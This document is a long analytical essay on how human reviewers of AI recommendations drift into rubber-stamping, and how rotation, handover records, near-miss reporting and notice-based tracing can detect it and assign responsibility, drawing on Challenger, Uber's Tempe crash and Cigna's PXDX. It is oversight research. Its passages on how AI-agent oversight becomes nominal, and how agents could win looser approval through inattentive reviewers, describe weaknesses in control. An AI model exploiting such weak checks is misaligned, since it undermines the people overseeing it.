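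Replacing the whole audit firm looks riskier. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years of a firm's work for a client, and no more likely after many years. Companies in trouble may change auditors more often, which could explain part of this, but a new firm also has a lot to learn about its client. The benefits office would be wise to move two or three caseworkers at a time and keep the rest in place.

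Newcomers can quickly lose their advantage if the existing team trains them. Someone outside the team should therefore train them from the written procedure and ask them after two weeks what their colleagues do differently from the procedure.

### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks use a brief, compulsory form of rotation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells them to keep employees in jobs such as trading and wire transfers away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It explains that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer to be continually present, but it gives no measurements of how much fraud the rule uncovers.

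In the Federal Reserve's October 2025 revision, another employee must process an absent colleague's daily work. The bank must cut off that person's remote access, and other staff may not carry out instructions from them. The absence must last long enough for pending transactions to clear. Managers document any waiver and tell the internal auditors. Small banks can consider continuously rotating assignments instead.

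A drifting caseworker usually has nothing to hide, so the benefits office would use the rule to compare caseworkers instead. For two weeks, someone from another team decides the claims that caseworker 17 would have received, which is only about 50. If caseworker 17 normally overrides 2% of recommendations and the substitute overrides 8%, the expected counts are one override and four, and a gap that small could easily be chance. But over a year, absences by all ten caseworkers would cover about 500 claims, and the expected counts would be 10 and 40.

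The substitute could also do a blind reread of some claims that caseworker 17 accepted in the previous month.

### Separating habit from a quota

With rotation, people who have been in the post for different lengths of time work under the same conditions. The office can then ask whether a decline follows the person's time in the post or the calendar. Suppose five caseworkers have reviewed claims for more than a year and five others arrive on February 1. Each group handles about 500 comparable claims a month, and the head of claims cuts the time target from ten minutes to four on March 4. Two different causes would produce different override rates:

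| Likely cause | Caseworkers | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit or time in post | Long-serving | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Habit or time in post | Newcomers | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Shorter time target | Long-serving | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Shorter time target | Newcomers | 8% | 3% | 2% |

If habit is the cause, the long-serving group's rate is already low in February, and the time target makes little difference to either group. An investigator would then look at how the team trains and supervises its staff. If the target is the cause, everyone's rate falls in the same week, even among people who have had only a month to form habits. The investigator would then check the March 4 entry in the log of working conditions, which names the person who approved the change.

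With 500 claims in each group, override rates of 2% and 8% correspond to 10 and 40 overrides. Random variation would usually leave the first count between 4 and 16 and the second between 28 and 52, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For two individual caseworkers with 100 claims each, the same rates would be only weak evidence of a difference.

Staggered arrivals make the comparison stronger. Suppose some caseworkers arrive in February and others in May. If each group's rate falls three months after its arrival, time in the post is the more likely cause. If both rates fall in August, something probably changed that month. If the office had replaced the whole team on May 1, it could not separate the effect of new people from anything else that happened that day.

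The comparison depends above all on assigning claims at random. Offices often give complicated cases to experienced staff, which can hide drift completely. In the earlier example, the AI system was wrong on 30% of complicated claims and 5% of simple ones. A long-serving caseworker who handled only complicated claims and caught 24% of the errors would override about 8% of recommendations. A careful newcomer who handled only simple claims and caught 70% of the errors would override about 4.5%, so the long-serving caseworker would look more vigilant despite missing a larger share of errors. The software should therefore assign claims at random within each level of difficulty, and caseworkers should not be able to trade them.

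How the office chooses whom to move also matters. Volunteers may be more conscientious than the people they replace, and a manager may use rotation to get rid of someone difficult. Drawing lots among qualified staff would avoid both problems.

Even with random assignment, the newcomers may be the ones making mistakes. They may override correct recommendations because they do not know the rules on seasonal work or a local employer's odd payslips. Per 1,000 recommendations, rates of 2% and 8% fit both of these situations:

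| | AI errors | Overrides by long-serving staff | Overrides by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-serving staff have drifted | 100 | 11 right, 9 wrong | 71 right, 9 wrong |
| Newcomers are inexperienced | 20 | 14 right, 6 wrong | 14 right, 66 wrong |

The Florida restaurant data have the same weakness, since a count of violations does not show which inspector was right. The office can find out which reviewers were right by having an expert recheck a sample of the recommendations that the long-serving group accepted. If newcomers' override rates later fall, rechecking their acceptances can show whether they have learned the rules or are accepting recommendations without reading them.

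### What rotation costs

A caseworker who has handled the same district for three years may know that one employer always reports wages a month late. A new caseworker will either miss this or spend an hour finding it out. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that Brazilian banks with higher staff turnover had smaller buffers against losses and lower profits. The effects were stronger when the banks lost more experience. Turnover is worse than rotation because people who leave a bank can't answer their successors' questions, but the study suggests that knowledge gained on the job is valuable.

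Rotation can also make it harder to attribute a failure. If three people hold a post in a year, each can say that the trouble began under someone else. This is one form of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied a bank that required its loan officers to rotate. They distinguish hard information, which management can verify, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of a borrower. When decisions rest on soft information, management cannot tell whether the officer or the successor is to blame for a bad result, so both have less reason to work hard. They find evidence that rotation hurts performance in such cases.

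Hard information gives successors a reason to put effort into the unfinished work they inherit, because management can see what they did with that work. The benefits office therefore needs to record what each person knew and did before the post changes hands.

### What a handover record must contain

Suppose caseworker 17 hands over the claims with irregular earnings to caseworker 4 at the end of June. The record might read:

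| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Post and period | Irregular earnings, March 1 to June 30 |
| People | From caseworker 17 to caseworker 4, assigned by the team leader |
| Authority | Can reject any recommendation but cannot change the time target |
| Conditions | System version 3.2, four minutes per claim since March 4 |
| Latest results | Team caught 50% of planted errors, reported May 3 |
| Unfinished work | 12 open claims, listed by number |
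| Warnings given | May 20: told the team leader that the system misses second employers. No reply |
| Successor's check | Reread 20 accepted claims and disagreed with three |
| Signatures | Both caseworkers, June 30 |

The dates should leave no gap or overlap, so that every decision falls within one person's period. For open claims, the log should also show who did what before and after the handover. The line on authority keeps caseworkers from being blamed for a time target they could not change.

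The May 20 warning is probably the most important entry. Without it, the team would lose what caseworker 17 knew when caseworker 17 left, and an investigator might conclude that nobody had noticed the problem. Because the warning is on record, the team leader has to explain the missing reply. From July 1, caseworker 4 also knows about the weakness and can reasonably be expected to look for second employers.

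Caseworker 4, the successor, has to check the work before signing, or they would be accepting the condition of work they had not seen. Disagreement on three of 20 claims is a reason to reread more claims, but it proves little about caseworker 17, because the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Signing also shouldn't make caseworker 4 answerable for old errors that a reasonable check would not have found.

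Managers need handover records even more than caseworkers do. Suppose the head of claims reads a report on May 3 showing that the team misses half of the wrong refusals, then moves to another department on May 10 without mentioning it. The new head finds the report on July 15. Between May 10 and July 15, nobody in charge of the quota knew about the decline, although the report was on file. The former head should answer for the week of inaction and for failing to pass the report on, and the new head for what happened after July 15. If the handover form had required a list of open alarms, the new head would have had to respond in May.

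## High-reliability practices and the reporting of near misses

Caseworker 17's warning of May 20 is on record only because the caseworker chose to give it. People who notice that checks are slipping often keep quiet, especially if they have skipped some themselves. High-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents, work hard to get such people to speak up, often by promising not to punish them. The most convincing way to keep that promise is to remove names from the reports, but attribution depends on those names.

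### Carriers, control towers and a nuclear plant

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that could easily have had a disaster but had not. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they relied on close observation because they did not yet know enough about such organizations to write a useful questionnaire.

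In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe aircraft carriers with a strict hierarchy and a young crew that turns over almost completely about every 40 months. Yet even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Officers may criticize the decision afterward, but they do not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often congratulate one who was right. Rochlin and colleagues also consider stable, unchallenging routine a major threat to reliability because it leads to complacency. Approving AI recommendations is this kind of routine when the recommendations are nearly always correct.

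Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles. Each has a practical version for the benefits office:

| Principle | What the office would do |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Investigate errors that caseworkers catch, as well as those that reach claimants |
| Reluctance to simplify | Check the quota, the screen and the system version before blaming a missed error on inattention |
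| Sensitivity to operations | Have the head of claims decide ordinary claims for one morning a month |
| Commitment to resilience | Rehearse switching off the AI system and reopening the decisions it affected |
| Deference to expertise | Let the caseworker who best understands irregular earnings halt all AI refusals of that kind, whatever their rank |

Preoccupation with failure would change the office's habits most. When a caseworker catches a wrong refusal, the office records a successful override and looks no further. Treating the catch as a near miss means asking how many similar errors got through. If reviewers catch a fraction *d* of errors, they miss (1 − *d*)/*d* for each one they catch, which is about 0.4 at a catch rate of 70% and nearly six at 15%.

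Suppose caseworker 4 rejects a refusal because the AI system counted the same job twice. The quality officer finds 40 accepted refusals of people with two employers, has someone reread them, and discovers the same mistake in five. The office can then pay those five people and report the fault to the vendor. It could not search for similar cases after each of the roughly 70 errors caught in a good month, so it might do so only for the first error of each new type.

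This attitude to success conflicts with a common plan for AI agents. The Singapore Consensus proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. That is sensible if the evidence comes from cases with known answers, but if it comes from reviewers who report few errors, an agent could gain more freedom because its reviewers were inattentive.

Staff can also have formal authority to stop the work but not use it. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes how the US submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing vessel, partly because a sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commander, even though their job descriptions required them to. The benefits office could run a drill by planting a batch of obviously faulty refusals and seeing whether anyone stops the work.

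### From a pilot's report to a change

Near-miss reporting needs a route from the person who saw the problem to someone who can fix it. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the program grew out of a 1974 airline crash whose investigators found that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. The FAA launched it in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA because it expected people to be more open with an agency that could not punish them.

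The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an incident or hazard on a form. A separate strip carries the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
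3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to ask the reporter questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
5. It alerts the FAA and others promptly to urgent hazards, and publishes findings from the reports periodically.
6. The FAA corrects the procedure, equipment or service that caused the problem.

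Fewer than 20% of reports enter NASA's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so filing a report does not guarantee that anyone will use it later.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA does not seek the reports from NASA or use them to punish anyone, apart from those about accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it may still make a formal finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

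- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to qualify for this waiver. Giving people a selfish reason to admit a mistake is a strength of the design. The receipt is another, because the reporter holds the only proof of who filed. A caseworker with a similar receipt for a warning could show it to an investigator months later, while a manager trying to find out who had complained would have no records to search.

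A reporting system can collect only what people notice. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude usually finds out, but a caseworker who has stopped opening income records may see nothing to report.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If caseworkers make 40 lapses a month and report 10% of them, the office receives four reports. If they later make 20 and report 40%, it receives eight, even though there were half as many lapses. If a manager set a target for fewer reports, caseworkers would probably meet it by reporting fewer of their lapses.

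### What an organization gives up by leaving out names

People admit lapses more readily when they do not expect punishment, but an investigator needs to know who did what. Just culture, a set of ideas about when an organization should blame its staff, is meant to address both concerns by basing the response on the type of conduct. In a common version, associated with the safety consultant David Marx, managers console a person who made an honest slip, coach one who took a risk without recognizing it, and punish one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

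This approach keeps names on the record, but staff can no longer be certain how their reports will be judged. A caseworker deciding whether to report having left ten files unread cannot know whether a manager will call it a slip or recklessness, and the manager may be deciding after a claimant has lost a home.

Drift also makes it harder to assign blame. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a similarly trained colleague might have done the same thing. In a team where everyone skips the records, the answer is always yes. Excusing the caseworker on that basis would be fair, but the managers should then have to explain how the whole team came to work that way, or nobody will be accountable for the decline.

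Separating reporting from discipline, as NASA's system does, gives people a firmer promise of protection but loses information. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the reporter another question or tell whether ten reports describe carelessness by ten people or by one. The records are therefore good evidence of a hazard but almost useless for deciding who was responsible for it.

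The benefits office could reduce that loss by removing the name of the person who lapsed but keeping that of the manager who learned of it. Suppose caseworker 4 tells a quality unit at another agency that they confirmed ten refusals without reading them. The unit removes the name and writes to the head of claims on June 24 that caseworkers are skipping records late in the day to meet the quota. It asks for a written answer by July 8. The head then has a decision to make, even though caseworker 4 remains anonymous.

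The ten claimants complicate this arrangement because some of them may have lost money, whereas near misses in aviation usually leave nobody to compensate. Anyone who reopens their claims could also look up who confirmed them. The quality unit could mix their ten claims with 40 randomly chosen ones and send all 50 for rereading without explaining why. The office would then correct the errors without learning which claims had prompted the check. The office would also have to say in advance whether a lapse that had already harmed a claimant counted as a near miss or, like an aviation accident, fell outside the protection.

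Someone could abuse the promise of leniency by reporting every reckless shortcut. The FAA addresses this by excluding deliberate violations and setting a five-year limit, but both safeguards work only if someone outside the reporting system discovers the violation.

### The launch waivers before *Challenger*

In the June 24 example, a named manager receives a warning and has to respond. NASA had a similar but more formal arrangement before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and it did not stop the drift.

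Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. Engineers had not expected the gas to touch the rings, but it damaged one on the second flight, in 1981. In June 1985, they took apart a nozzle joint from a recent flight and found that its main ring had never sealed. The gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches, almost twice the predicted maximum of 0.090, and had also damaged the backup ring.

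Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a launch constraint. This formal hold applied until NASA had either resolved the problem or found sufficient reason to believe it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle *Challenger* Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reconstructs what followed:

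| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19, 1985 | NASA headquarters receives a detailed briefing on the damage, which concludes that it is safe to keep flying |
| December 10, 1985 | Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, asks NASA to close the problem |
| January 15, 1986 | Mulloy and a Thiokol manager sign a certificate of flight readiness that does not mention the O-rings |
| January 23, 1986 | NASA's tracking system lists the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error |
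| January 28, 1986 | *Challenger* breaks apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard |

A Thiokol engineer proposed closing a problem that his team was still trying to fix. When asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Because of the mistaken entry, the last flight went ahead without even a waiver. The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. *Challenger* failed at a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster, and nobody had placed a constraint on field joints.

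The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision to launch lacked crucial information. It found that NASA's top two levels of shuttle management knew of neither the constraint nor the six waivers. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing that warned about cold weather was cut to a single page that did not mention temperature by the time it reached the top-level review. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Nobody had invited a safety representative to that discussion, according to the commission's chapter on safety staff.

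Managers that night also examined only the flights with damaged rings, which seemed to show no pattern with temperature. Across all flights, the rings had been damaged on all four launched at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. An office makes the same mistake if it examines only the cases where staff overrode the AI and ignores those where they accepted its output.

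Diane Vaughan began her study of the Challenger launch expecting to find misconduct. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account of her work by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her finding that the actions she had thought were rule violations fully complied with NASA's rules. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, had compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers' own analyses had convinced them that flying was safe.

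Vaughan, in *Changing NASA* (2006), criticizes the commission for blaming middle managers for failures that arose from budgets, schedules and organizational structure. NASA's readiness review had four tiers and was supposed to be adversarial, but the senior tiers relied on the project engineers' analysis. If those engineers had come to see the damage as normal, each later approval only confirmed their view.

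In the commission's view, signatures can work as safeguards if signers receive the facts and waivers automatically go to someone more senior. Vaughan's account implies that adding signatures helps little when all the signers rely on the same analysis. Some of the commission's own evidence supports her. Headquarters had much of the necessary information after the August briefing, five months before the accident, and the commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but the flights continued.

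The later loss of the shuttle *Columbia* also fits Vaughan's account. After *Challenger*, NASA had astronauts take part in the final readiness review and sign the launch authorization. Over the years, managers had come to accept foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and in 2003 a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged *Columbia*. The loss is an imperfect test of the commission's remedies, however, because the commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA, and NASA created the office without that authority.

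Mulloy's constraint had a date, a named official with authority, and evidence, which helped investigators attribute part of the drift but did not prevent the accident. Mulloy accepted a commissioner's point that NASA had relaxed its criteria when damage exceeded its expectations. A waiver process would do more to prevent accidents if the organization decided in advance what result would rule out a waiver. For example, if the head of claims waives a drift alarm, the form could state that a catch rate below 40% will stop the system. A second consecutive waiver could require approval from someone outside the office who has seen reread claims as well as the head's summary. Nobody responsible for the problem should be able to mark it closed.

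### What happened when hospitals adopted the principles

Most research on the results of high-reliability programs comes from health care. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) found only 11 studies published between 2016 and 2025. It concluded that the programs are associated with better patient safety, but the studies with the best comparisons had less encouraging results.

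The most favorable figures come from 32 American children's hospitals that trained staff in high-reliability principles. Over three years, serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements in hospital care could account for some of the fall.

Sawyer and colleagues compared 18 Veterans Affairs facilities that adopted a program with 121 that did not. The 18 gained more on survey measures of teamwork, openness about errors and just culture, and they reported more safety events. Adverse events rose slightly at these facilities and fell at the others, perhaps because staff at the 18 were reporting more of them. Serious events did not differ significantly, but they are rare enough that a real improvement could be hard to detect.

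At one VA hospital, reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients after a program began, and reports of near misses that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42. Reports of actual serious events did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues contradict their own results in their discussion, where they list this hospital as one where serious events fell.

It is also uncertain which part of a program matters. *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) surveyed children's hospitals and found no link between a hospital's overall high-reliability score and serious harm. Hospitals with higher scores for safety culture did have less harm, but only 25 of the 95 invited hospitals entered the analysis. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient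 handling injury* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) compared 124 VA facilities and found that neither how long a program had run nor how staff rated it predicted how often employees injured themselves moving patients. Better staffing predicted fewer injuries in some models, but not after accounting for facility size and complexity.

The best-supported benefit is therefore that people report more. That is useful to an organization trying to detect drift, but the benefits office would have to measure its catch rate to learn whether its caseworkers were missing fewer errors.

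### Perrow's and Sagan's objections

The Berkeley researchers were partly answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail no matter how well people run them. These systems are so complex that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. On this view, extra safeguards can make failure more likely by adding complexity.

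The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls behind an apparently excellent record. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. A faulty circuit at an airfield in Wisconsin then sounded the wrong alarm and sent pilots to nuclear-armed interceptors. Sagan also argued that organizations learn little from such incidents, because people who fear blame hide them or describe them as successes.

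La Porte replied that his group had asked how some organizations performed so much better than theory predicted, and had never claimed that good organization could prevent every accident. This is a fair defense of the research, but it means we should expect less from the principles. Roberts herself acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what a high-reliability organization is, and that they usually choose their cases because of their good records. Less successful organizations may follow the same practices.

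Perrow's argument applies only weakly to the benefits office, because a refusal can wait a day for a second reader and one bad decision does not set off another. The argument applies much better to AI agents that make payments or change software within seconds, using one another's output. A reviewer with the authority to stop these agents may not have time to do so.

Drift also differs from the sudden combinations of faults that concerned Perrow. Vaughan points out that a long build-up gives people more opportunities to intervene, and the build-up to the *Challenger* accident lasted more than four years from the first damaged O-ring. Sagan's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the reports themselves. NASA's aviation reporting system partly answers it by removing much of the reason to hide a mistake. But that system relies on an outside agency, and few organizations that use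 AI have access to one.

### AI developers and near misses

For years, researchers have urged AI companies to learn from these organizations. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for attention to how developers could become high-reliability organizations and for more sharing of information about incidents. Some recent work instead applies the principles to AI agents themselves. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on them to organize groups of AI agents, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) maps all five principles onto a system in which several agents do the same task and compare answers.

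*The Six Sigma Agent* interprets deference to expertise as combining several "expert" opinions into a consensus, which loses part of the original idea. On an aircraft carrier, one sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck can stop the launch even if everyone else thinks the deck is clear, whereas a majority vote would overrule that sailor. The paper warns that people may rely too much on a more reliable system, and it keeps human checking in place, but its five principles do not cover the people who do the checking.

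*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection they need. Protection is easy to overlook because it matters only when a reviewer objects. An AI company could check for it by looking at what happened to the last few people who delayed a release or halted an agent, including in their next performance reviews.

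Incident reporting is less developed for AI than for aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses adverse event reporting for AI and cites NASA's confidential system as an example from another field. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public databases of AI incidents, which held 905 and 657 entries in May 2024. Anyone can submit reports to either, but neither offers an incentive. Only one, the AI Incident Database, explicitly accepts near harms.

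A public database is also the wrong place for most reports of reviewers' own lapses. If a reviewer approves 50 agent actions without reading them and then notices that the next one would delete customer records, the near miss is worth investigating, but publishing it could reveal confidential information and get the reviewer fired. An AI company could send such reports to an outside body that removes the reviewer's name, reports the hazard to a named executive and keeps a dated copy of the executive's answer.

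## Whether the records let later responsibility be traced

When the head of claims reads on May 3 that caseworkers now miss half of the wrong refusals, the head has notice, meaning evidence that something is wrong. The head then decides what to do about the report, even though nobody decided that the caseworkers should drift. If the head can be blamed for later errors because of that decision, then audits and planted cases help to establish who is responsible as well as to detect the decline. Uber and Cigna both kept records of how their staff supervised an automated system, and the two cases show how far such records can help to establish who is responsible.

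### The argument from notice

The argument runs in three steps:

1. The May 3 report tells the head that the share of wrong refusals caseworkers miss has risen from 20% in January to 50%. The head has the power to act on it and can foresee more wrongful losses if nothing changes.
2. The head changes nothing. Once enough time has passed for a remedy to work, this is a knowing omission with a date.
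3. In late May, a caseworker confirms a wrong refusal that a careful check would have caught. The loss is of the kind the report described, so responsibility for it traces back to the head's omission.

The last step assumes that a careful check would have caught this particular refusal. Nobody can know that about one claimant, but the office can estimate how likely it is. Let *m*₀ be the share of errors that caseworkers missed before the decline and *m*₁ the share they miss now. If careful caseworkers catch everything that careless ones do, the share of missed errors due to the decline is:

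1 − *m*₀/*m*₁

The miss rate rose from 20% in January to 50% in late May, so the decline in checking explains 60% of the errors missed in late May. Of every five people whose wrong refusals got through then, three would have kept their benefits under January's standard, and two would have lost them anyway. If the miss rate had risen only to 25%, the decline would explain 20% of the missed errors.

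The second step allows time for a remedy. If new caseworkers take six weeks to start and the head began hiring on May 4, the errors of late May don't count as the result of inaction. The head might still have to explain why the office did not suspend the system in the meantime.

On this argument, responsibility goes to whoever received the report and could act on it, often a manager. The caseworker who clicked "confirm" in late May may not have known that the team was missing more errors. Caseworkers also have notice if the office gives them their own results on planted cases, but all they can do is read more carefully within the time the quota allows.

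The argument does not explain how the drift began or make anyone responsible for the errors that came before the report. Suppose the AI system produces 100 wrong refusals a month and the miss rate rose steadily from 20% to 50% over the four months before May 3. In that case, about 60 more wrong refusals got through before the head knew than would have at a 20% miss rate. Some of those may trace back to the person who cut the time target in March, or to the person who chose to update the chart only once a quarter, but there may be nobody to blame for the rest.

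### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it to leave emergencies like this one to the operator in the driver's seat.

The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Vasquez's lawyers said she was instead looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to LAist's *Backup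 driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

Several earlier events bear on whether anyone else was responsible:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 to February 2018 | Uber reviews some videos from inside the cars and finds 18 operators breaking its phone policy |
| September to October 2017 | Uber reduces the crew of each car from two operators to one |
| March 13, 2018 | A manager, Robbie Miller, emails executives about safety problems |
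| March 18, 2018 | The crash |

Uber's decision to use one operator per car instead of two had an approximate date and a foreseeable risk. The second operator had noted unusual events on a laptop, and Uber gave the remaining operator a tablet that made this easier. Having one person per car also let the company run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard, since a second person could have spotted a hazard or reminded the first to watch the road. Uber called the change an operational decision, but that description doesn't identify who made it, which an investigator would need to know to trace responsibility.

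Uber could also have checked how its operators behaved when they were alone. Cameras recorded them, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The company recorded only the checks that found an infraction, so it could not say how many it had made. The 18 offenders it found would have been an emergency in 20 checks but might have been reassuring in 2,000. Uber's rules required dismissal for using a phone while operating a car, yet the company dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the rest.

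The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, had no reprimands, and received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The reward criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required checking whether she watched the road.

Miller's email is the closest thing in the case to the May 3 report. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). He added that some operators seemed poorly vetted or trained, and that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal. He also asked Uber to put a second operator back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before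 fatal accident* (2018). Gizmodo lists the recipients as the head of the self-driving unit, the vice president for software, and five other executives and lawyers.

The email therefore had a date, evidence, a proposed remedy and at least one recipient with authority. Its timing weakens it as a basis for blame, because Uber could hardly have hired and trained a second operator for every car in five days. Uber could have parked the cars within hours, but it is less clear that a reasonable executive would have done so because of one email from a manager who, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), left the company that month. That depends on what else the recipients knew and what they did between March 13 and March 18.

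The autumn decision is the better candidate. Whoever approved it had about five months to find out whether operators paid attention when they were alone. The cameras were already installed, and evidence of phone use was coming in. Research showing that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines was already decades old.

The unit had no safety division, so its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Giving an unprepared person the title meets only the second requirement.

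A prosecutor from another Arizona county reviewed the evidence in the criminal case because the local office had worked with Uber. In a letter dated March 4, 2019, the prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability for Uber as a corporation and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser felony on July 28, 2023, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The lesser felony was endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber shared the blame because, with one person in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

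If the NTSB is right about the phone, no tracing is needed to blame Vasquez, because she knew the rule against phones and could have put hers away. But Uber can be responsible too. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber could have paid for most of these measures a year earlier.

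### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Uber could monitor its reviewers but seldom did, while the health insurer Cigna kept a close count of its reviewers' work. Cigna's PXDX system flags tests and treatments that are not on the company's list of those accepted for a patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signs the denials. In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 at a time in about ten seconds.

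At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take Cigna's doctors 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate. These figures are strong evidence that nobody was reading patients' files, but they don't show how many denials were wrong, because a doctor can approve a correct recommendation as quickly as an incorrect one. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, but a count of wrongly denied claims would have been far more useful to an investigator.

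Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It has also said that PXDX uses neither AI nor an algorithm, that reviews happen after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim.

Alan Muney, the former executive who led the development of PXDX, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed its cases because manual review would have been an administrative burden. If he is right, this is not a case of drift, and a drift audit would have found nothing, since the doctors had no careful practice to begin with. The decisions that matter are the ones to create and extend the system.

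Two of those left traces. A former official who helped conceive the program said the team thought it might be in a legal gray zone, sent the idea to the legal department and got approval. The approval counts in the official's favor if the lawyers knew the doctors would not open files, but much less if the lawyers did not know.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year, save about $2.4 million and create "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Whoever approved the change had a forecast of its effects on patients, which makes the approval much closer to a decision point than any doctor's 1.2-second review. But the forecast covered all the denials, including any that were justified, so it does not show that anyone expected the system to make mistakes.

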